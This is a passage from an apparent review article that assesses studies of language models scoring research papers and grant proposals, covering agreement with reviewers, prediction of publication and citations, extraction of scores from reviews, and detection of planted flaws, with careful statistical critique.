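All three models gave accepted papers significantly higher ratings than rejected ones, but none distinguished oral papers from posters. The reviewers' ratings differed clearly between rejected papers, posters and oral papers. Reviewers' ratings ran from 0 to 10, but no model gave a 0 or a 10. Gemini rated every group higher than the reviewers did. GPT-5.4 and Claude gave rejected papers and posters ratings close to the reviewers' but rated oral papers lower.

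Here, the AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez do not give AUCs, but their test statistics allow an estimate. The statistics match the reported p-values only if the test compared 100 accepted papers with 50 rejected ones, half the numbers stated in the paper. On that assumption, the estimated AUC was 0.79 for GPT-5.4, 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.69 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.92 for the reviewers.

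The reviewers have an advantage partly because the conference bases its decisions on their reviews. Each human rating was also an average over several reviewers, while each model gave a single rating. Averaging several runs of a model might have revealed a difference between posters and oral papers too small to show in one rating. The test therefore doesn't prove that the models cannot recognise outstanding work.

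Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an AUC of 0.71 on the 504 papers in *Style over Substance?*, which is useful but far too weak to base decisions on. The AUC also doesn't measure whether the model has biases, such as a preference for papers written with a model's help, which a later section discusses.

Baumann and colleagues compared the human and AI-written reviews that ICLR 2026 received. Detection software had classified 21% of the conference's 75,800 reviews as fully AI-generated. On the 8,015 papers with at least one review of each kind, the average human score predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.822, compared with 0.710 for the average score from AI-written reviews. Part of the gap arises because papers usually had more human reviews to average. On the 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the AUCs were 0.798 and 0.751.

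This is not a clean test of a model's judgement. Someone who submits a model's text as a review may still choose the score. The people making the decisions could also read the AI-written reviews, so those scores may have influenced the outcomes they appear to predict. (Predicting a decision from the text of the reviews, without the paper, is a different task, which the next section covers.)

### Later publication in finance journals

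*How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* compared GPT-4o's scores with publication decisions that the scores could not have affected. The researchers collected 276 papers from the 2024 meetings of the American Finance Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research, and gave the model the full text of the version presented at the meeting. They used a simple prompt to request a referee report, a recommendation, an overall score from 0 to 100, and scores from 0 to 10 for originality, significance, correctness and exposition (how clear and well organised the paper is). They averaged four runs per paper. Only 18 of the papers (6.5%) had appeared within two years in one of the field's three leading journals (the *Review of Financial Studies*, the *Journal of Finance* and the *Journal of Financial Economics*).

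The researchers used logistic regression, which relates the log odds of publication to the score and a set of control variables:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × score + controls

Here p is the probability of publication, and the score is in standard deviations. The controls include the paper's length, the number of authors and the authors' standing. The estimate of b for the overall score was 0.495, so a score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds of publication by e^0.495, or about 1.64. This raised the probability of publication by an average of 2.9 percentage points across the papers. Dividing 2.9 by the base rate of 6.5% gives the study's headline figure, a 44% higher chance of publication.

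That figure has limited practical use. A paper with an average chance of appearing in a leading journal within two years would go from 6.5% to about 9.4%, so it would still probably not appear in one. The estimated increase is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 5.5 percentage points. GPT-4o's overall scores had a mean of 81.9 and a standard deviation of only 2.4, so an editor would need scores for many comparable papers to know whether 84 was a good score.

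The result is still evidence that the scores contain some information about editorial decisions. It also held when the researchers counted publication in any of ten finance journals. A conference had already selected the papers, which probably made them harder to tell apart than ordinary submissions.

### Reputation and memory

GPT-4o could have produced this result without judging the papers, by favouring well-known authors, because the files included names and affiliations. The regression therefore controls for whether any author worked at one of the top 20 finance schools, how often the most successful author had published in the three journals, and whether any author had recently helped to edit one of them. None of these predicted publication in this sample, perhaps because the conferences had already selected for reputation. About 82% of the papers had an author who had already published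 in one of the three journals.

The researchers also tested whether the score worked better for some authors than for others. Its coefficient was 0.693 for papers without an editor among the authors and about 0.09 for papers with one. For teams with at least one experienced author it was 0.516, compared with about 0.17 for teams of early-career researchers. Neither difference is statistically significant, and only 30 papers came from early-career teams. If the second difference is real, the model helps editors least when they have the least other information. These checks cover only the kinds of reputation the researchers measured, so scoring the papers again with the names removed would test the effect of reputation more directly.

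GPT-4o could also have drawn on training data about what happened to the papers. Those data end on 1 October 2023, and the first of the papers to reach a journal went online on 28 October. The data therefore could not have covered the publications themselves, but they might have included an author's web page mentioning that a journal had invited a revision. To check, the researchers asked GPT-4o in a new conversation for each paper's publication status. It replied that it did not know for 96% of the papers when given only the title, and for 90% when given the authors' names as well.

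The remaining answers look like guesses. Given titles and names, GPT-4o labelled 10.4% of the unpublished papers as published, but only 7.4% of the published ones. The researchers added these labels to the regression. If the score had depended on GPT-4o's memory of the papers, its coefficient should have fallen, but it stayed almost the same, at 0.491 with the labels based on titles and 0.466 with those based on titles and names. The researchers also left out a paper whose journal GPT-4o had identified correctly, because its authors had submitted it there before the training data ended.

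Testing a model's recall cannot detect every influence of memory, because GPT-4o might score a paper higher for a familiar argument even if it cannot name the journal. But the test is much stronger than the one Zhu and colleagues used for their conference papers. They asked GPT-5 mini whether it had seen each paper or its reviews before, and discarded the reviews where the answer was yes. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez had the simplest protection because they used papers newer than the models' training data.

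### Correctness and importance

The researchers then repeated the regression with each of the four narrower scores in place of the overall score. They also tested two possible improvements. In one, they gave GPT-4o the full text of *How to Write an Effective Referee Report* (Berk, Harvey and Hirshleifer, 2017), which advises that most submissions are correct and that decisions often depend on importance. In the other, they replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. The table shows the coefficients, with an asterisk for those significant at the 5% level.

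| Score | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with guide | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.495* | 0.203 | 0.806 |
| Correctness | 0.691* | 0.758* | 0.677* |
| Exposition | 0.667* | 0.007 | 0.490 |
| Originality | −0.069 | −0.189 | −0.148 |
| Significance | −0.141 | −0.228 | 0.389 |

Scores for correctness predicted publication in all three versions, while scores for originality and significance never did. The guide did not help, and the overall score no longer predicted publication when it was used. The researchers think that telling a model that importance matters does not give it the judgement to recognise importance. They conclude that "LLMs can check whether research is right, but not whether it matters", and recommend that models do the technical check while people judge the contribution.

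The evidence for this division is weaker than the conclusion suggests. With only 18 publications, all the coefficients are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the coefficient on GPT-5's significance score runs from about −0.18 to 0.96, so the true value could be as large as the coefficient on correctness. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning effort, so its results are a poor test of whether a stronger model judges importance better. The researchers found a similar pattern in 41 accounting papers, but only five of those appeared in a leading accounting journal, far too few for a regression with seven variables.

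The study also did not check whether papers with low correctness scores contained more errors, so the link between those scores and publication does not prove that the model found errors. GPT-4o's scores may instead reflect how close each paper was to being finished, since a paper that has been revised several times is usually clearer and more careful than a first draft and is likely to reach a journal sooner. Liu and Shah's *ReviewerGPT?* (2023), which *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* cites, offers more direct evidence that a model can find errors. The model it tested found about half of the errors planted in short papers, but was wrong more often than not when it had to choose the better of two abstracts.

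### Predicting citations

Citation counts show how much other researchers used a paper, regardless of what its reviewers thought of it. In *MIRAI* (2026), GPT-4o read the titles and abstracts of 62,555 papers from early 2024 and estimated how many citations each would receive. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.336 with the papers' citations over the next two years. A model trained to predict citations, using only information available by the end of 2023, reached 0.581. The trained model's top 5% of papers received 36.7% of all citations, compared with 23.4% for GPT-4o's top 5%.

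*ForeCite* (2025) reports an even higher correlation of 0.826 between its trained model's predictions and articles' monthly citation rates. The model had access to the articles' text but relied heavily on titles and abstracts. The two results are not directly comparable because the articles and citation measures differ.

Papers on popular topics get more citations because more people work on those topics, so a model can predict citations well by learning which topics are popular, without identifying good work. *SciImpact* (2026), a set of tests for models, reduces this problem by having models predict which of two papers from the same field will have more impact. It tests predictions of citations, awards, patents and media coverage separately, since a paper can succeed at one and fail at the others.

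It is not clear whether models predict citations better than reviewers do. In *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025), reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.14 with citations after five years, compared with 0.21 for scores from the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Huang and Zhou found the opposite for conference submissions. Reviewers' scores had a rank correlation of 0.568 with citations, compared with 0.238 when GPT-4o mini was simply asked for a score. The best of the five methods they tried, scoring papers in groups of five, reached 0.380.

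The reviewers had an advantage in that comparison, because their scores help to decide which papers the conference accepts, and acceptance probably brings a paper more readers and citations. For four of the five methods, the link with citations came mainly from separating likely acceptances from likely rejections rather than from ranking the accepted papers. Only group scoring seemed to add information about later citations beyond the reviewers' scores. Huang and Zhou also ranked the five methods separately by how well they matched the reviewers' scores, the conference's decisions and the citation counts, and got a different order each time. The method that agrees best with reviewers may therefore not be the best one for finding influential papers.

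The difference matters most for good papers that reviewers reject. Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, trained a system on citations instead of reviewers' opinions and tested it on 2,365 papers that had been published after an earlier rejection. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.612 with citations. Among the 1,000 most cited of these papers, the correlation was 0.776, compared with 0.492 for the reviewers' ratings. This comparison favours the system because it was trained to predict citations, which the reviewers were not trying to do. Rasool and colleagues call citations a noisy stand-in for scientific value and suggest using the score only as an optional warning to editors that a paper may deserve another look.

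## Reading scores and judgements out of written reviews

In the tests described so far, the model judged the paper itself. A model can also read an existing evaluation and identify the grade or verdict it expresses. Researchers need to do this with the models' own reports, and it also lets them study thousands of human reviews without reading them all. The task is harder than it sounds because many evaluations contain no clear verdict.

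### Extracting a score from a model's report

*Designing large language model prompts to extract scores from messy text* describes the simplest version of the task. Thelwall started with hundreds of thousands of replies from three open-weight models that had graded articles on the REF scale. He removed duplicates and discarded similar-looking replies by hand, which left 1,446 varied and awkward replies. Some stop early because of a length limit, and others contain no score.

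As in the standard procedure, the correct answer is the report's overall score. If there is no overall score, it is the average of the three criterion scores, and if any of those is missing too, it is −1, which stands for a missing score. For example, a report with criterion scores of 3*, 2* and 3* but no overall score has a correct answer of (3 + 2 + 3)/3, or 2.667. If the report broke off before the third score, the answer would be −1. A score of 95 also counts as missing because it is not on the scale. The phrase "world-leading" without a number counts as missing too, although the REF uses it to define 4*.

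With a simple prompt, GPT-4.1 mini gave the correct answer for 1,050 of the reports, or 72.6%. When one report began with 3* and then gave 4/5 for each criterion, the model answered 3.6 instead of 3. Ordinary reports should produce far fewer errors, since Thelwall chose these for their difficulty from at most about 61,000 distinct reports. If the model had answered correctly for all the rest, its error rate across the full set would have been about 0.6%. The rate in ordinary use is probably between 0.6% and 27%.

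Even rare misreadings can matter because the scores fall in a narrow range. Suppose a model gives an article 3* in all five runs, but the program misreads one score as 4*. The article's average rises from 3 to 3.2, which puts it ahead of every article with five correctly read scores of 3*. That could be most of the other articles, since a model may give nearly every article 3*. Such random errors weaken the correlation with expert grades.

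Missing scores can change which articles a study covers. In *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores*, the program rejected any Gemma 3 reply with text before the number, because the first number after text was often a score for a single criterion. Replies were limited to ten tokens, so those that began with a discussion usually ended before reaching a score. The same articles tended to lack scores in all ten runs, and one set of results covered only 1,856 of the 2,780 articles. The correlation for that set is therefore not strictly comparable with the others.

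Extraction can also distort comparisons between models, because models format their answers differently. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, measured this effect for 36 models on questions with known answers. They told the models to finish with the words "Final answer" and used a fixed pattern to extract what followed. On mathematics questions, the pattern failed on more than 60% of the answers from Llama 3 70B, which lowered its measured accuracy by 29 percentage points and its rank by about 13 places. Studies of quality scores could have the same problem if their extraction rules suit some models better than others.

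### The tone of human reviews

Human reviews are harder to interpret because the reviewer may never state an overall verdict. On average, though, the wording of a review reflects the reviewer's verdict. *Large-scale language analysis of peer review reports* (2020) measured tone with three older programs. Reports recommending acceptance were the most positive, followed by those recommending minor revisions, major revisions and rejection.

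Verharen (2023), in *ChatGPT identifies gender disparities in scientific peer review*, asked ChatGPT to rate 572 reviews of 200 neuroscience papers in *Nature Communications* for favourability and politeness, each on a scale from −100 to 100. For a subset of the reviews, ChatGPT's favourability ratings explained 91% of the variance in the average ratings of seven people. Two programs based on word lists explained 13% and 7%. However, the reported p-values imply that the subset contained only about seven reviews, so the corresponding correlation of 0.95 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.71 to 0.99.

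ChatGPT's favourability ratings for different reviews of the same paper had an intraclass correlation of only 0.055. Verharen takes this as evidence that peer review is subjective. But errors in ChatGPT's readings would also lower the figure, and so would the narrow range of papers, since a highly selective journal had accepted them all.

### Predicting decisions from the text of reviews

Wen (2026), in *Decoupling Scores and Text*, compared how well reviewers' ratings and their written comments predict whether ICLR accepts a paper, but did not try to predict the ratings themselves. Wen used about 30,000 submissions from 2021 to 2025 and reserved those from 2025 for testing. Predicting acceptance whenever the average rating was above 5.8 was right for 90.7% of the papers, and the best trained system reached 91.0%. The best result from text alone was 81%. Since ICLR accepted about 32% of the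 2025 papers, always predicting rejection would be right about 68% of the time.

Wen concludes that the text is a much less reliable guide than the ratings, but the 91% comes from a system trained on earlier decisions and the 81% from a language model without such training. Comparing the same model's accuracy with each kind of input is fairer.

| Model | Ratings | Whole review | Weaknesses only | Strengths and weaknesses |
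|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 74% | 72% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 76% | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% | 78% | 72% | 74% |
| Qwen-turbo | 76% | 67% | 73% | 78% |

GPT-5 did clearly better with the ratings than with the text. For Gemini and Claude, the best of three text results was only three points below the ratings result, and for Qwen it was two points above, though picking the best of three favours the text. The figures for these four models are all whole percentages, unlike those for the other methods, which suggests that Wen tested them on only about 100 papers. With that sample size, 81% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 72% to 87%. The text classifiers that Wen trained on earlier years reached at most 73%, so ratings are probably the better guide, but by how much is uncertain.

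Predictions were least accurate for borderline papers with conflicting ratings, at about 50%. Wen examined rejected papers that had seemed likely to be accepted. Their ratings averaged 5.63, compared with 4.41 for papers whose rejection was easy to predict. Ratings were spread about as widely in both groups, but papers in the hard-to-predict group tended to have one unusually low rating, as in 8, 6, 6 and 3. Wen interprets this as a veto, in which one strong objection outweighs the other reviewers' approval.

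The evidence for a veto is incomplete because Wen compared these papers only with easy acceptances and easy rejections. If ICLR accepted just as many papers with ratings such as 8, 6, 6 and 3, the low rating would not have been decisive. The right comparison is with accepted papers that had the same average rating.

### Whether politeness hides the verdict

Wen attributes the poor results from text to reviewers softening criticism with praise. Using a list of positive and negative words, Wen found that more than 60% of the comments on nearly every aspect of a paper were positive, even when ICLR had rejected it. Reviews of the unexpectedly rejected papers were slightly closer in tone to reviews of easy acceptances than to reviews of easy rejections.

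The positive comments may have causes other than politeness. ICLR reviews have a section for strengths, so a reviewer who follows the form will write something positive about almost any paper. The unexpectedly rejected papers also had higher ratings than the easy rejections, so their warmer comments may show that most of the reviewers liked those papers. Word lists are also a crude way to measure tone, as Verharen's small test suggests.

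Zhou, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Which Review Aspect Has a Greater Impact*, trained a classifier on 5,063 hand-labelled sentences and applied it to *Nature Communications* reviews of papers published from 2016 to 2020. Neutral sentences were the most common, followed by negative ones, and positive sentences were much rarer, although the journal had accepted every paper. This is the opposite of the balance at ICLR, and the different journal, review form and method may each explain some of the contrast. The classifier labelled 81% of the test sentences correctly. People also found the task difficult, and pairs of annotators agreed on only 62% to 68% of the sentences.

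It may also be hard for a model to separate politeness from approval. In Verharen's study, favourability explained 60% of the variance in politeness. Reviewers may be more polite about papers they like, but ChatGPT may also rate a review as less polite simply because it is critical.

### Measuring how demanding the reviewers were

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science*, used a model to extract much more than tone. They took 1,000 *Nature Communications* papers from each year from 2017 to 2024 and gave the model all the reviews and authors' replies for each paper. A fixed prompt told it to split the reviews into separate points, match each point with the authors' reply and score the pair from 1 to 10 on four scales:

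- opinion strength, from a cosmetic problem (1) to a fatal flaw (10)
- constructiveness, from dismissal without guidance (1) to a complete plan for repair (10)
- comment quality, from a clear misreading (1) to an observation that could reshape the paper (10)
- revision cost, from correcting a typo (1) to redesigning the study or collecting an entirely new dataset (10)

The prompt described every score on each scale. It also asked the model to classify the type of criticism and the authors' response, and to record whether the reviewer raised the point again. If the reviewer did not, the model counted the point as resolved, even when there was no later round of review. Jiang and colleagues call a review demanding if it combines strong criticism, high-quality comments and a high revision cost.

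They checked the extraction by repeating it with four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and the correlations between the models' results were all above 0.65. They also looked for telltale words and found, for instance, that terms such as "fatal" and "not convincing" were more common in reviews with high scores for opinion strength. Finally, they compared Claude's results with three expert procedures for identifying the papers with the highest and lowest scores, and report good agreement.

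These checks make it unlikely that the scores are arbitrary, but they don't rule out shared errors. Different models can misread a review in the same way, and two of the three expert procedures used AI. The third check covered only the extremes, where agreement is easiest. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not verified every decision about how to split the reviews or match the replies.

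Papers with more demanding reviews received more citations in the three years after publication. The regression coefficients for the logarithm of one plus the citation count were 0.038 for opinion strength, 0.049 for comment quality and 0.096 for revision cost. A paper whose average revision cost was one point higher therefore had about 10% more citations, compared with about 4% for opinion strength. Constructiveness had no clear association with citations. Strong criticism was most closely associated with citations when it concerned the paper's novelty or contribution, and had no association when it concerned methods.

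The association could arise even if tough reviewers don't improve papers. Ambitious claims may attract both closer scrutiny and more citations. The absence of rejected papers from the sample could also produce it. Suppose editors accept a severely criticised paper only if it seems important, but accept a mildly criticised one either way. Severe criticism will then be more common among the important published papers than among the others, even if it changed nothing.

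Differences between fields are another possible cause. The regressions adjust for the year, the number of reviewers and rounds, and several features of the author team, but not for the field. Revision costs were higher in medicine and engineering than in sociology, and citation rates also differ between fields. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot show whether stricter review causes higher impact. Better evidence would come from following rejected papers as well, or from randomly assigning similar papers to more and less demanding reviewers.

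### Whether the judgement was right

A model can read a review correctly even when the reviewer is mistaken or unfair. In *Use of ChatGPT to Explore Gender and Geographic Disparities*, Sebo (2024) used GPT-4 with Verharen's prompt to score 291 reviews from nine medical journals. The median favourability was 27 for papers from the Middle East, Latin America and Africa, compared with about 60 for papers from elsewhere, but only ten papers came from the lower-scoring regions. GPT-4's repeated scores agreed almost perfectly, although Sebo measured agreement after discarding the highest and lowest of five scores. He did not compare the scores with human readings. As Sebo acknowledges, even perfect readings could not show whether the reviewers were biased or the papers were weaker.

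Random assignment can help separate such explanations. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other* (2024), a model rated the politeness of reviewers' posts discussing papers, with some reviewers anonymous to each other and others not. Because the groups were random, the papers' merit should be largely similar in both, and the model's errors matter less if they are similar in both too.

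To check whether a criticism is correct, a model has to compare it with the paper. If a reviewer complains that an experiment is missing, the model must look for it in the paper. *ReviewScore* (2025) tested how well models detect misinformed points in reviews, using human annotators' judgements as the standard. Agreement was modest for the five commercial models tested, with a kappa between 0.34 and 0.38, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. On the part of the test covering reviewers' claims, kappa was at most 0.17, and for GPT-5 it was 0.02.

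## Tests on grant proposals

Few studies have tested models on grant proposals, because funders keep rejected applications and their reviews confidential to protect unpublished ideas and the applicants' reputations. Without rejected applications, researchers cannot test whether a model can distinguish them from funded ones.

Confidentiality also restricts the choice of model. In *Scientific Text Analysis with Robots applied to observatory proposals*, Jerabkova, Boffin and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT grade five proposals for observing time at the European Southern Observatory, with permission from the astronomers who wrote them. They warn that a reviewer who used ChatGPT this way would break the observatory's confidentiality agreement, and that only a model running on local computers would be acceptable.

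ChatGPT's grades were too close together to separate the proposals. They were also more generous than the human reviewers' grades, by an average of 0.58 on the observatory's scale, where 1 is the best grade and 5 the worst. In *What is the Role of Large Language Models* (2024), ChatGPT-4 gave 1.5 to every proposal in another small set, while human reviewers' grades ranged from 1.8 to 3.8. When the researchers told it to use the full scale, it reordered the proposals at random.

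The two main studies of grant scores instead used medium-sized open-weight models from 2025, chosen because a funder could afford to run them. The results are therefore weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

### Swedish fellowships from 1994

Sandström and Thelwall avoided the confidentiality problem by using old applications. Swedish law gives the public access to official documents, including 142 applications for postdoctoral fellowships that the Swedish Medical Research Council received in 1994, along with their scores. The applications were already well known from *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (1997), in which Wennerås and Wold found that women had to be much more productive than men to get similar scores.

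The applications existed only on paper, so Sandström and Thelwall scanned them, converted the images to text and corrected the errors by hand. Gemma 3 27B translated the Swedish ones into English, and Sandström, a native Swedish speaker, checked the translations. Sandström and Thelwall also removed personal information and figures.

Six models then scored each application five times from its title and summary, and five times with the main text added. The prompt called for scores from 0 to 4 for the research question, methodology and applicant's competence, the criteria the experts had used in 1994. It included the year several times so that the models would not mark down research for being out of date. The table shows the rank correlations with the experts' average scores, as Thelwall and colleagues later listed them.

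| Model | Title and summary | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Magistral Small | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.21 | too few valid scores |

As with journal articles, no model did better with the full text. The differences between models could easily be due to chance, since a correlation of 0.33 from 142 applications has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.17 to 0.47. Gemma 3's 0.33 was also the highest of 11 results, which averaged 0.22, so it probably overstates how well that model performs. The models' scores correlated more strongly with one another, at 0.34, as the Sheffield study also found for journal articles.

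The human figure of 0.62 is the correlation between two panels that scored the same applications. It is based on only 26 applications, with a confidence interval of 0.32 to 0.81. Sandström and Thelwall describe the best result as about half the correlation between reviewers, but they acknowledge that individual reviewers probably agreed much less than the panels did. If each panel's score were the average of five independent opinions, for example, a correlation of 0.62 between panels would imply a correlation of only about 0.25 between individuals. One individual's score would then correlate at about 0.39 with the other panel's average, not far above Gemma 3's 0.33.

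The experts also had information that the models lacked. Swedish medicine was a small field, so the experts may have known the applicants or their laboratories, while the models scored competence from text without personal details. If the experts did favour men, this would also have lowered the models' correlations, because the models could not reproduce that preference without information about the applicants' sex.

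### Four UK funding calls

Thelwall and colleagues' UKRI study is much larger and more recent. Its 2,267 proposals came from four calls in 2023 that were open to any topic. Two of UKRI's councils, the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC) and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), ran two calls each. The researchers could read the proposals only inside a secure computer system with no internet access, and UKRI's staff had to install any software. This ruled out ChatGPT and limited the number of models they could try.

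Academics who specialise in the topic scored each proposal from 1 to 6. If it did well enough, members of the funding panel then gave it a provisional score from 0 to 10 before their meeting. The panel's final scores were not available.

The models saw only two sections of each proposal, the vision and the approach. The reviewers also read about the team, the budget and the ethical issues. Thelwall and colleagues kept the criteria for these in the instructions, partly because the approach section might contain something relevant to them. They wrote a long and a short version of the instructions for each research council and combined each with five wordings of the request, which gave ten scores per proposal. Gemma 3 27B did best overall. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 32B and Qwen 3 32B, had lower correlations with the reviewers' scores in all four calls.

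The next table shows the mean scores, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Call | Proposals | Reviewers | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPSRC 1 | 524 | 4.37 (0.82) | 4.70 (0.29) |
| EPSRC 2 | 709 | 4.34 (0.87) | 4.73 (0.31) |
| ESRC 1 | 282 | 4.27 (0.81) | 4.61 (0.35) |
| ESRC 2 | 752 | 4.09 (0.83) | 4.86 (0.25) |

Score compression makes any fixed pass mark useless. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a pass mark of 4 in the second ESRC call would reject nearly half the proposals on the reviewers' scores but almost none on Gemma 3's. The longer instructions worsened the compression, making scores higher and more tightly bunched in all four calls.

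Gemma 3's scores are not comparable between calls either. The reviewers gave the second ESRC call the lowest average score, but Gemma 3 gave it the highest. The file format may partly explain this, because UKRI supplied that call's proposals as plain text and the others as PDFs that the researchers had to convert.

Gemma 3's ranking was more useful than its scores. Its average score over ten runs had a mean rank correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average score and 0.17 with the panel members' average. A funder who used Gemma 3's scores to choose the better of two proposals would agree with the reviewers' average 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

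### Individual reviewers and averages

Gemma 3's scores correlated at 0.26 with the average of several reviewers' scores, while individual reviewers' scores correlated with one another at 0.24. These figures are not directly comparable, so they don't show that Gemma 3 did slightly better than a human reviewer. Thelwall and colleagues also compared Gemma 3 with one reviewer or panel member at a time.

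| Call | Gemma 3 and a reviewer | Two reviewers | Gemma 3 and a panel member | Two panel members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPSRC 1 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| EPSRC 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| ESRC 1 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| ESRC 2 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Mean | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.38 |

Gemma 3 agreed with a reviewer less than another reviewer did in every call. The formula for averaging runs also works for averaging reviewers, and it shows that the two results for Gemma 3 are consistent. If three reviewers correlate at 0.24 with one another and Gemma 3 correlates at 0.19 with each of them, its correlation with their average should be:

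0.19 × √(3 / (1 + 2 × 0.24)) = 0.27

That is very close to the observed correlation of 0.26. By the same calculation, a fourth reviewer who correlated at 0.24 with each of the three would correlate at 0.34 with their average. Gemma 3 can therefore be compared fairly with a human reviewer on correlation with the average (0.26 against 0.34) or with individual reviewers (0.19 against 0.24). Either way, its correlation was a little over three quarters of the human reviewer's, although it did not see much of the application.

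The gap is much wider for panel members, but the comparison is unfair because they could see the reviewers' scores and comments when they gave their own scores. Reading the same reviews would make their scores more alike even if their opinions of a proposal differed. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that panel members may also use the scale more consistently, because each of them scores many proposals. Giving the model the reviews too would help to separate these explanations.

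Other studies have made this comparison less carefully. *IdeaScientist* (2026) had models and two experts score 50 research proposals written by AI systems. The scores of the three best models correlated at 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average, and the two experts' scores correlated at 0.56 with each other. The study calls these levels comparable and treats the models as a reasonable substitute for experts. But compared with a single expert instead of the average of two, the models would correlate at only about 0.45 to 0.52, so all three agreed with an expert somewhat less than the experts agreed with each other.

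Comparisons with human reviewers can also make models look worse than they are. Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Better Ideas*, collected 70 one-page proposals from student teams. Four models' scores had rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.46 with the human reviewers' average, compared with 0.58 for individual reviewers. But that average included each reviewer's own score. If three reviewers scored at random, each one's scores would still correlate at about 0.58 with the average of the three. The human figure may therefore reflect little real agreement, and the study cannot show that the reviewers did better than the models.

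### Telescopes and neutron beams

Large scientific facilities also choose between proposals, usually short requests for time on an instrument. Ding, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities*, tested a language model on proposals for three instruments at the Spallation Neutron Source in Tennessee. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare every pair of proposals in each round, rather than score each proposal, and calculated a ranking from the wins and losses. A round of 50 proposals needs 1,225 comparisons, which would cost less than six dollars at the prices they report.

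The rank correlations with the human ranking ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8 across rounds, and many were around 0.6. These are much higher than the UKRI results, but the way ties were broken inflated them. When two proposals had the same human score, Ding and colleagues ranked them by the model's result, and they used the human scores to break ties in the model's ranking. If every proposal had the same human score, this rule would produce a perfect correlation. The amount of inflation depends on how many ties there were. Ding and colleagues also report that the correlations rise to at least 0.5 after removing the 10% of proposals with the largest disagreements, but removing disagreements will raise almost any correlation.

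Ding and colleagues then checked which accepted proposals led to publications. The model's ranking was, as they conclude, no worse than the human one at identifying productive projects, but neither was much help. On their measure, where a value near 0.5 means rank and publications are unrelated, the model averaged 0.48 and the reviewers 0.47 for one instrument, and the model 0.54 and the reviewers 0.51 for another. Because rejected proposals got no instrument time, the test could not show whether either ranking would have identified good projects among them.

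Astronomers publish the abstracts of successful proposals for the Hubble Space Telescope but not the rejected ones. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *AstroReview*, therefore made substitutes for rejected abstracts by damaging 13,411 successful ones. They deleted some sentences, shuffled the rest and replaced precise details with vague ones. Their system, based on the open-weight model Qwen 2.5 72B, accepted 87% of the originals, which is the figure they emphasise, but also 53% of the damaged copies. Averaged over both kinds of abstract, its accuracy was 67%, slightly below the 69% for a simpler version with one simulated reviewer. The test also measures how well the system detects damaged writing rather than weak science, since each copy described a project that had already won telescope time.

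### Planted flaws

Planting specific flaws in proposals gives a better idea of what a model detects. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) planted 42 kinds of flaw in six EPSRC proposals from one computer science department. They inflated budgets, removed important team members, deleted explanations of acronyms and changed the aims of the funding call so that the proposal no longer fitted. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b reviewed the altered proposals, and three other models judged whether each review had criticised the planted flaw.

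The reviews caught only 21% of the flaws. They did best on poor fit with the call (41%) and worst on unclear writing (6%). Thorne and colleagues suggest that models are so good at guessing what an unexplained term means that they don't treat it as a problem. The model caught 29% of flaws when the proposal was divided into sections, compared with 17% when it read the whole proposal at once. Combining five simulated reviewers with different priorities did no better than a single reading. It is hard to know how bad these figures are without a test of how many flaws human reviewers would catch, but they may help explain score compression, since a model can't lower a score for a serious weakness it misses.

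The scores were also inconsistent. When the model read the whole proposal, a single score had a reliability of 0.14, so most of the variation came from differences between runs. Reading section by section raised the reliability to 0.50. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging five scores from the whole proposal would raise it to about 0.45, so repeating the simpler method would give most of the same benefit.

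### How the scores could be used

Sandström and Thelwall, and the UKRI study, suggest several uses for such scores, most of which leave the decision to people. The UKRI study suggests that a funder might accept a model's decision on its own in exceptional cases, such as emergency funding or very small grants. Every use depends on how much information the scores contain, and the UKRI figures allow a rough check of this.

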